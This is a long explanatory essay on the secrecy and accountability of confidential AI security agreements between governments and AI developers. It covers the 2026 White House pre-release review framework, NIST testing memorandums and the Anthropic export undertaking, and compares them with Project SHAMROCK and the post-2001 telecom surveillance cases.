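# Accountability of confidential security agreements between governments and AI developers

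## What these agreements are and what it means to answer for them

A confidential security agreement is an arrangement between a government body and a company on a security matter, with a text or terms that are not public. It may or may not be classified, and it may be legally binding or only record what the parties intend. A prominent example is the voluntary framework that the White House finished by 1 August 2026, under which AI developers let the US government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest American developers, commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The final text has not been made public. Officials showed it to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

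Governments make such agreements because the companies hold the models that governments want to examine. The newest models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, but no US federal statute required developers to submit them for testing when the framework took shape. Federal policy has relied largely on voluntary evaluations and partnerships with industry, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Whether outsiders can hold the parties to an agreement accountable depends on its legal form, why its text is secret and what accountability requires.

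### Five legal forms

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. The testing center, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, used this form for its first agreements, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and by November 2026 CAISSI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding, and the Congressional Research Service noted that they made no provision for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements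 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A cooperative research agreement is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and results. Congress created this type of agreement in 1986, and NIST used it for the consortium of companies and universities it assembled for the AI Safety Institute. Under a procurement contract, the government buys a product or service, such as a model or the right to run one on a classified network.

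A voluntary framework sets out one procedure for every company that chooses to take part. The White House framework rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, however, taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

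In a negotiated undertaking, a company gives assurances so that the government will lift a restriction or not impose one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Both sides announced the outcome on social media, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5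 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The table sets out the usual position for each form in US law.

| Form | Does it bind? | Who signs? | Must anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually not | An agency official and a company executive | No |
| Cooperative research agreement | Yes, as a contract | The head of a federal laboratory and the partner | No; the agency may protect commercially valuable results from disclosure for up to five years |
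| Voluntary framework | No | Possibly nobody: officials write it and companies opt in | No, unless the order or statute behind it requires publication |
| Procurement contract | Yes | A government contracting officer and the company | Basic data on the award, unless classified, but not the full text |
| Negotiated undertaking | Not usually as a contract, but the government can restore the restriction | The company gives assurances, and an official may record them in a letter | No |

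Whether an agreement is legally binding does not reliably show how much pressure a company is under to keep it. Anthropic's undertaking may be unenforceable as a contract, but Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke it, and those controls had already taken two products off the market. A memorandum carries no such threat unless the agency has some other power over the company.

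A document can be non-binding and still have to be published. Since 2023, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress important non-binding documents agreed with foreign governments and, with some exceptions, to publish them. US law has no general equivalent for documents agreed with companies.

### Classified, unpublished and commercially confidential

People often call all of these texts "secret", but a government can keep a document from the public on quite different grounds.

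Information is classified when an authorised official judges that its disclosure would harm national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it, and passing it to others can be a crime. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified process to measure a model's cyber capability. The threshold above which the government reviews a model is also classified, Axios reported, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

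An unclassified but unpublished document carries no such judgement; the agency has not released it. The executive order did not designate the framework as classified, and policymakers had expected to read it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the order did not require publication either. A White House official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

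Commercially confidential information, such as a trade secret, a customer list, or the design of a model, belongs to a company. Disclosing it can harm the company's business, and federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime under the Trade Secrets Act.

Different people can end each kind of secrecy. Only an official with the authority to declassify can release classified text, whereas an agency can publish unclassified text whenever it likes and a company can consent to the release of its own information. Anyone can also request the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers federal agency records, subject to nine exemptions. An agency that refuses must state its legal ground.

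Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued in September 2026 to obtain the White House framework. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the text appeared to be unclassified, since officials had acknowledged it and disclosed it to private companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government refused to release the framework on 30 October, citing the exemption for classified records among other grounds. It also withheld the names of the trusted partners, the organisations cleared to use a model before its general release, partly as confidential commercial information.

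### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

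Each part of the definition excludes something that might be mistaken for accountability. A press release doesn't qualify because it is addressed to the general public rather than to anyone in particular. A briefing doesn't qualify if nobody may question the speaker. Consequences must be possible, but they need not actually follow. They also need not be fines or court orders, since Bovens counts a call for a minister's resignation and the collapse of a public reputation. On this account, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because a published document may never be read by a body with the power to act on it.

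The obligation to give an account is harder to establish when an agreement is voluntary. Bovens does not count an actor as accountable if it is free to give whatever account it pleases, but he accepts that the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in voluntary audits. An agreement that companies are free to stay out of can therefore still be accountable, depending on whether a company or agency that has joined must answer to somebody.

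Most security agreements make the company answer to the agency, at least in part. The agency can examine a model, ask about it and object to what it finds. Whether the agency and the company must both answer to anyone else is a separate question, and the most important outside bodies are legislatures, courts and the public. A legislature can summon officials, refuse money and change the law. Courts can order the release of documents and set aside unlawful decisions. The public, including journalists, researchers, customers and voters, can criticise and can withdraw its votes or its business. Bovens doubted whether public panels and interest groups yet amounted to full accountability, since they often lacked any power to judge or punish. Auditors and inspectors can expose a failure but usually depend on a parliament to compel a remedy.

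Outsiders do not know whom to question when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is unclear who is answerable for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The White House framework makes this problem likely. Various administration officials will conduct the reviews, with no single agency in charge, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

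### How a voluntary agreement escapes all three

A new policy usually reaches a legislature as a bill or a request for money. Executive Order 14409 required neither, because the president signed it and agencies carry it out with funds Congress had already appropriated. Members of Congress can still ask questions. In August 2026 they began asking why the testing center had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. But they can ask only after somebody notices that something is missing, and the programme does not need a vote that they could withhold until they got an answer.

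A US court usually reviews an agency's decision only if the decision is final and has harmed the person who sues. A request that a company accepts may not meet either condition. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners vetted by the government, at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reported. Protect Democracy told the court that there was no public order for OpenAI or anyone else to contest. The Commerce Department did issue an order to Anthropic that month, and a company called Legion LegalTech sued the United States eleven days later. That order gave a court something to examine, although the government had not made it public either, as Just Security observed.

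The public usually has its say through the rulemaking process. US agencies must publish their general rules and, for most binding ones, invite comments beforehand. Officials can treat a non-binding text as exempt from those duties. The White House framework did go through a round of comments, but only the companies that had received the draft could take part.

### The dispute over secrecy

Defenders of confidentiality first argue that the documents contain sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny, the government asserted in its letter of 30 October that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", and said the names of trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. If those names were published, attackers would also learn which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model.

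Confidentiality also helps keep companies willing to take part. The Congressional Research Service noted that developers that join may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of simulated attacks on it. A company that can refuse such questions has less reason to answer them if its rivals can read the reply.

Critics reply that unpublished terms work as regulation that nobody can check. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes Protect Democracy's lawsuit as describing a "secret de facto regulatory regime". People with otherwise different aims share this objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears an arbitrary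 and burdensome system, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they worried that customers would drift towards models that appeared to have government approval.

Secrecy may also discourage companies from agreeing to review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that firms left out of the briefing would decline review because they knew too little about it. The White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons.

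The security argument is strongest for thresholds and partner names, which an attacker could use. It is much weaker for procedure, because an attacker would seem to gain little from learning which officials conduct a review or how a company can contest the result. Outsiders most need these procedural terms to judge whether the government is treating companies fairly. The government says it could not separate out a releasable part of any of the 30 records it found, but outsiders cannot see the records, so only a judge can test that claim.

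### Four questions for any agreement

Bovens's definition yields three questions that apply to old agreements as well as new ones. A fourth tests whether secrecy was really the obstacle.

- Who knew the terms? Knowing that an agreement exists is not enough. A legislator who has read the text in a closed room knows its terms, even if the public does not.
- Who could question them? The questioner must be someone other than the parties, such as a committee, a judge or an auditor, with some means of obtaining an answer.
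- What consequence could follow? A new law, a court order, a lost contract or a ruined reputation would all count, provided that somebody was in a position to bring it about.
- What changed when the terms came out? A leak or a lawsuit can reveal an agreement and leave the practice as it was. In that case something besides secrecy was protecting the parties, and publication alone would not have been a remedy.

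## Project SHAMROCK and the telephone companies

From August 1945 to May 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the US government copies of international telegrams under a programme called SHAMROCK. The Army began the programme, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took it over when President Truman created the agency in 1952. No statute authorised the arrangement, and the companies could later find no record of its terms. After the attacks of September 2001, private companies again helped the NSA in secret, and this time customers sued a telephone company. Enough time has passed since both episodes to see what legislators, judges and the public learned and what they could do about it.

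### What the companies handed over

Most of what outsiders know about SHAMROCK comes from *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate. The committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme to affect Americans. RCA Global and ITT World Communications supplied nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union International supplied only certain foreign traffic and stopped in 1972. Nobody knows how many telegrams the government read, but the NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month in the programme's last two or three years.

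At first the companies supplied paper tape and microfilm, which government staff sorted mostly by hand to find the messages of foreign targets. RCA Global then began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search it electronically. The agency kept a "watch list" of Americans whose communications it wanted to select, and from 1967 the list included people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. The NSA could now pick their telegrams out of the daily tapes, although the arrangement had been made to collect foreign governments' telegrams. It never told the companies about this new use, and they never asked.

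### Assurances from officials

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to international telegrams. In peacetime, section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade telegraph staff to divulge messages. On 18 August 1945, days after the fighting stopped, the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies to continue giving it access. An ITT official refused. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT and RCA then agreed, provided that the attorney general approved.

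The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part. The committee found no proof that Attorney General Tom Clark gave the approval in 1945, but copying began within weeks. In March 1946 an Army official wrote that two of the companies were in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the operation was legal.

The companies asked for firmer promises in 1947. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. His successor, Louis Johnson, renewed the assurance in 1949. The committee found no sign that the companies sought another, although the programme ran for 26 more years.

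Forrestal's office tried to change the law. In June 1948 officials explained the problem to the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, and the Senate committee approved an amendment in closed session. But the vote was not unanimous, and the Defense Department did not want a Senate floor debate, so the bill went no further. Two senior legislators therefore knew about the arrangement, but later members do not seem to have known. In November 1975 Senator Gary Hart complained that nobody had told Congress before that year, according to the Church Committee's hearing record (1975). The documents about the 1948 effort turned up the following April.

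Knowledge of SHAMROCK had also faded inside the government. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that as far as he knew, no president after Truman had heard of it. He was unsure about most attorneys general and defense secretaries, though he had briefed Defense Secretary James Schlesinger in 1973. Within the NSA, the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for the program, and only two people held the manager's job in 23 years.

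The companies were no better informed. Middle managers assumed that somebody had settled the legal question when the arrangement began. Some RCA and ITT staff in Washington believed they were supplying the FBI. When a Western Union vice president came across the NSA's microfilm machine in 1968, the company asked the agency's courier on what basis it was there, and he said he did not know. This was a variant of Bovens's problem of many hands, because the people who had made the decision had left and their successors had never had to justify it.

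### How Congress found out

In early 1975 Congress had no working oversight of the NSA. L. Britt Snider, the Church Committee lawyer who investigated SHAMROCK, recalled in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (1999) that the two Senate committees responsible for the agency's funding each had one staff member cleared to see its information. These staff members had budget data but knew of nothing improper. Snider and a colleague worked for weeks without making progress.

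The first clue came from the CIA. Schlesinger, as its head, had told employees to report past abuses, and their recollections filled about 800 pages. A presidential commission passed these to the committee in May 1975. One entry mentioned a New York office the CIA had provided for the NSA to copy telegrams. Snider asked the NSA about it and waited weeks without an answer. The committee then sent written questions, and the NSA offered to brief only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower. In August *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had been eavesdropping on Americans' international communications. Snider thought the leak had probably come from the committee's own staff. After the article appeared, the NSA agreed to explain itself.

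Schlesinger, now defense secretary, had already ended the programme on 15 May. The NSA's reasons were that SHAMROCK no longer produced much of value and that the risk of exposure had grown.

President Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to them in person. Tower conceded that the programme was "wrong and without the law" but argued that disclosure would help an adversary. Senator Richard Schweiker thought disclosure was more likely to embarrass the government than to damage security. The committee voted to publish, largely on party lines, and Church read the report into the record on 6 November 1975, naming the three companies. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had published information over a president's objection that it was classified.

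The executive branch controlled much of the evidence during the congressional investigations of SHAMROCK. It refused to send witnesses to the public session on the project. Leppert (1976), in *House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights*, told a White House colleague that five witnesses appeared under subpoena before a House subcommittee in February 1976 and declined to testify, on written instructions from the attorney general or a senior defense official. The NSA had assured the Senate committee that it had examined all its documents on SHAMROCK, but in March 1976 the agency produced another file, which held the Army's record of the 1945 negotiations.

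### What the 1978 law changed

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally required the government to get an order from a special court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The court sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side, but its judges are independent of the agency seeking the information.

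The act also replaced the kind of assurance that Forrestal had given with a written certification from the attorney general or another authorised official, which a company could obtain to protect itself from lawsuits. The certification had to state that the law required no warrant or court order, that the request met all statutory requirements, and that the government needed the company's help. A company could refuse an improper request, as AT&T later acknowledged in court.

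Snider, who became the CIA's inspector general, saw the effects from inside the government. He wrote that officials and companies put their agreements in writing, lawyers reviewed them, and the NSA adopted strict rules on Americans' communications. He published this assessment shortly before the most difficult test of those rules.

### Cooperation after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance inside the United States without the court orders that FISA required. According to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), the NSA intercepted the content of international calls and internet messages and collected metadata, the records of who had contacted whom. Bush renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days for more than five years. Between 2004 and 2007 the government brought the collection under FISA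 court orders in stages.

*The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and Bush acknowledged that part in a radio address. AT&T customers sued the company in early 2006 in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, supplied internal documents that he said described equipment that sent a copy of internet traffic to a secret room in San Francisco.

The government intervened and asked the judge to dismiss the case under the state secrets privilege. This is a rule of evidence, made by judges rather than by Congress, that keeps information out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court gave the rule its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military air crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The head of the responsible department must personally consider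 the matter and then formally claim the privilege. If the judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose state secrets, the judge must exclude the evidence, however much the other side needs it. The judge must dismiss the whole case if its subject is a state secret, or if the missing evidence leaves the plaintiffs unable to prove their claim or the defendant unable to present a valid defence.

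People who sued over SHAMROCK had already lost because of the state secrets privilege. *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* (2006), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts *Halkin v. Helms*, an earlier suit by former Vietnam War protesters. The trial judge let their SHAMROCK claims proceed because Congress had already published so much about the programme. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1978, reasoning that confirming or denying whether the NSA had acquired a particular person's messages would reveal the agency's capabilities to a skilled analyst. The protesters therefore could not obtain evidence that the programme had affected them, even though a Senate report had described it.

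In *Hepting*, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. Aftergood (2006), in *Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case*, called this a rare denial of a state secrets claim. Walker reasoned that the government had admitted to a surveillance programme that could not exist without a telecommunications company, and that AT&T had said publicly that it helped the government when asked. To decide what was still secret, he considered only public admissions and denials by the government and the companies. He set aside press reports and Klein's sworn statement, so the lawsuit continued because of official acknowledgement rather than the leak that had prompted it.

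Walker also declined to apply an older rule under which courts refuse to hear disputes over secret contracts with the government. The rule applies to people who agreed to secrecy, such as a spy suing for unpaid wages, and AT&T's customers had made no such agreement.

### How Congress ended the suits against the companies

While the case was on appeal, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. Under section 802, a court must dismiss a lawsuit against a company accused of helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certifies that one of five grounds applies and substantial evidence supports the certification. Three of the grounds cover help given under court orders, certifications or directives that existing law provided for. The fourth covers help with the programme that Bush had authorised, if its purpose was to detect or prevent a terrorist attack and a written record supported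 the request. The fifth applies if the company gave no help.

The judge may read classified evidence in private but cannot reveal which ground for dismissal the attorney general used. So when Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified the cases against the telephone companies, the public could not tell whether a given company had obeyed a court order, joined the warrantless surveillance programme or given no help at all. Judge Vaughn Walker dismissed the suits in 2009.

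The customers argued that Congress had given the attorney general the power to cancel their rights. In December 2011 the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the immunity, JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law* (2011) reported. The court said in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011) that Congress had made the decision itself and had limited the attorney general to the grounds listed in the law, and that a judge still checked the evidence. It also stressed that customers remained free to sue the government.

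On the same day that it upheld the telephone companies' immunity, the Ninth Circuit revived *Jewel v. NSA*, a suit against the government over the surveillance. Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) noted that the Justice Department could still ask for dismissal on state secrets grounds. The department did, and the plaintiffs lost in the trial court in 2019 and on appeal in 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The judges had upheld the immunity partly because people could still sue the government, but *Jewel* ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

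### The inspectors general's review

The 2008 act also ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the whole programme, including the role of private companies. They interviewed about 200 people. Several of the most important people they approached, including former Attorney General John Ashcroft and the Justice Department lawyer John Yoo, declined or did not reply.

The inspectors sent a classified report to four congressional committees in July 2009 and released a short unclassified one. The unclassified report found that the programme had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a *New York Times* account quoted in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), published by Nancy Pelosi's office. *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program*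 (2009), from the National Security Archive, noted that the unclassified report also criticised the Justice Department memoranda that had declared the programme lawful. The full report added that restrictions on who could know about the programme had impeded the Justice Department's legal review, and that the CIA had never systematically assessed whether the programme worked.

The public waited six years for a partly declassified version of the full report, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2015) released in response to a FOIA lawsuit by *The New York Times*. In January 2016 the same lawsuit led to the release of further passages from the office's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

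### Whether oversight worked

The argument that oversight worked, though late, rests mainly on what followed the disclosures. A Senate committee established the facts about SHAMROCK and published them against the president's wishes, and Congress later passed a law that put a court between the NSA and the companies. After 2005 the surveillance moved under that court's orders, a process that had begun before the press reports. The 2008 act gave four committees a full account. Its supporters in the Senate argued that section 802 expanded judicial review, because a judge could now examine evidence that the state secrets privilege would otherwise have kept out of the case.

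The opposing view is that the public learned of both programmes largely by chance, and that Congress blocked the lawsuits people brought once they knew. The record mostly supports the first claim. In thirty years, no routine audit, budget hearing or report to Congress exposed SHAMROCK; it was exposed by an internal CIA inquiry, a special committee that existed for little more than a year, and a leak. Another leak exposed the later programme in 2005. Some members of Congress had received secret briefings on it, but the lawsuits and the inspectors' review began only after the press had reported it.

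Luck explains only part of this. The 1975 leak mattered because a committee with subpoena power was already investigating and could continue after the newspapers stopped covering the story. The reforms also gave companies that received improper requests after 1978 a statute to point to, which the telegraph companies had lacked. The people whose messages the government had taken gained the least, as *Halkin*, *Hepting* and *Jewel* all ended without a judgment on whether the programmes were legal.

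### The companies' defence

The telegraph companies said they had acted out of patriotism, and the committee found no evidence that they received money or favours. Officials had told them that the president approved and that national security required their help. The companies did not know that the NSA was selecting Americans' telegrams. Tordella told Snider that exposing the companies would discourage others from cooperating for years.

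The Senate Intelligence Committee made a similar case for the telephone companies in 2007. It warned that companies facing years of litigation might refuse even lawful requests. It also found the lawsuits unfair to any company with a valid certification. Such a company had a complete defence under FISA, but it could not show the certification to a judge because the government claimed that even its participation was a state secret.

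This last argument is strong, since the government had asked the companies for help and then withheld the proof that would clear them. It would have justified letting a judge see the certification in private. It less clearly justified immunity for companies that had joined the warrantless programme without the certification that existing law required.

Emergency is a weaker justification for SHAMROCK. The war was ending when the Army made its request, the companies' lawyers had told them not to agree, and executives stopped asking for assurances after 1949. The executives also knew they were handing over their customers' private messages, even if they did not know who was reading them. After September 2001 the emergency was real, but the authorisations continued for more than five years, and by then a statute specified what paperwork companies should demand.

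Tordella's prediction did not come true. Customers sued the telegraph companies and a House subcommittee berated their executives, but Snider found that relations between the agencies and private firms endured. Companies helped the agencies again in 2001. This is evidence against the claim that publicity destroys cooperation, although the comparison is imperfect because FISA had offered companies legal protection in the meantime.

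### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

SHAMROCK and the later programme took people's private messages without their consent. Under a testing agreement, an AI developer lets officials examine its own product, which it is free to show to anyone. Such an agreement therefore does not involve the main wrong in the surveillance cases, unless an agency also asks for customers' conversations with a model. The NSA's later partnership with Google, which concerned the security of the company's systems, is a closer parallel.

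Lawsuits are less useful as a check on AI agreements than on communications surveillance. Telegraph and telephone customers could at least try to enforce their privacy rights, but a member of the public who suspects that a model test was careless, or that officials favoured one developer over another, has no comparable claim.

Hart's objections to SHAMROCK in 1975 apply more directly. He feared that companies might one day threaten to withdraw unless the government granted a benefit or dropped an investigation. The committee found no evidence that this had happened. But AI developers have more to bargain over than the telegraph companies did, because the government that tests their models also buys them and can restrict their export.

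Companies can also keep relying on assurances after the officials who gave them have left, and officials can use the material differently as technology changes. The legal scholar Jon Michaels has proposed reporting duties to expose such changes in intelligence partnerships. An AI developer has more reason than a telegraph company to ask what officials are doing with the material, because it owns the model and the trade secrets, but it has much less reason to ask whether the tests are strict enough to protect everyone else.

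## Pre-release testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Since August 2024, five AI developers have agreed to let the testing center examine their models before release, but none of the agreements' text appears to be public. Britain has published memorandums with three of the same companies. Those documents cover much more than testing, however, and the terms on which the British AI Security Institute obtains unreleased models are also private, so outsiders in both countries depend on what officials and companies choose to disclose.

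### The American agreements

The AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, announced its memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST said each would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce the risks. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Sixteen companies had already given the Biden administration voluntary safety commitments, but the memorandums went further because they let officials review the models, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

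NIST had said the tests built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but the testing continued. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that the center had helped both companies find security problems in their systems. NIST referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for details.

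When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it also said the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The changes reflected directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. A spokesperson said the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so the 2024 press release may not describe the two companies' current agreements accurately.

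In the May announcement, NIST disclosed that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It said that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a test that leaves them in place may measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gave regular feedback. The agreements also supported testing in classified settings.

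Classified testing lets officials use secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, but the center cannot decide on its own to publish classified results. It also may not lead these tests. By November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed leading unclassified evaluations among the center's duties and named no agency as leading the classified ones.

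### Terms that remain private

NIST's announcements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agreements. They do not specify how long before release a company must hand over a model, or whether it may hold one back. They also do not specify whether a company can veto or edit a report about its model, which other agencies may receive the results, what the center must do if it finds a serious danger, or whether the agreements expire.

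The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models or the findings. Users of a new model usually cannot learn from the government whether the center tested it. Developers' safety documents are sometimes more informative. However, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American center. Without seeing the terms of the agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the center found nothing, the companies left out its findings, or the agreements required confidentiality.

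NIST answers FOIA requests about its AI work. Feathers (2024), in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, requested the agendas and minutes of the consortium attached to the AI Safety Institute, and NIST released documents. But that request was for records of the consortium's meetings, not for the testing agreements.

The best-known requests of 2026 would not cover the agreements either. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026) describes four requests that Protect Democracy sent on 7 August to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices. The requests concerned the White House framework and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and none went to NIST. Protect Democracy could therefore win its lawsuit without anyone outside the government and the companies seeing a testing agreement.

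NIST would probably respond to a direct request by citing the FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information. That exemption could protect a description of an unreleased model, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold a clause on who decides whether to publish a report. FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

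### How the center's public record shrank

The center and its British counterpart briefly published what they learned from pre-release testing. In late 2024 they issued detailed joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No law required those reports, so officials could stop issuing them at any time. In 2026 officials restricted, in several steps, what the center could tell the public.

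The first step was to remove the May announcement from the Commerce Department's website. The page was gone by Monday 11 May, six days after NIST published it. Visitors saw an error message, and the link later redirected them to the center's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department and the White House gave no immediate explanation. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed Executive Order 14409. The deletion concealed very little, because NIST had also emailed the text as a bulletin, but it showed that officials outside the center could withdraw even a press release about agreements that the companies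 had openly joined.

More importantly, the June article reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. The center continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

The halt was only partial. The center finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, at its release. On 23 July the American and British testers published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary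 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so the developers had presumably given them special access under the testing agreements. The average of 28.5 steps is therefore one of the few recent results that the public has because of those agreements. However, the written findings describe the leading American models only as a group, while reporting Kimi K3's results and weaknesses individually.

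The difference may be partly because the center can test a Chinese model already on the market without asking its developer, but needs an American company's cooperation to test an unreleased one. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* uses the example of road safety. The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. It can buy those cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot make secrecy a condition of the test.

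The AI Action Plan told the center to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited reports that the center no longer published findings on this subject (Khanna, 2026).

The center still publishes methods, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. In early December NIST was inviting comments on the center's draft guidance about measuring how much AI systems help people with dangerous tasks, and it had issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing. The center also published assessments of Chinese models after the June instruction. Reports on individual American models, which would show how the agreements work, seem to be missing.

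### Questions from Congress

On 26 June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). The Associated Press dated Congress's questions about the missing reports later, to August. Budd supported the administration's aim of protecting critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued that published findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

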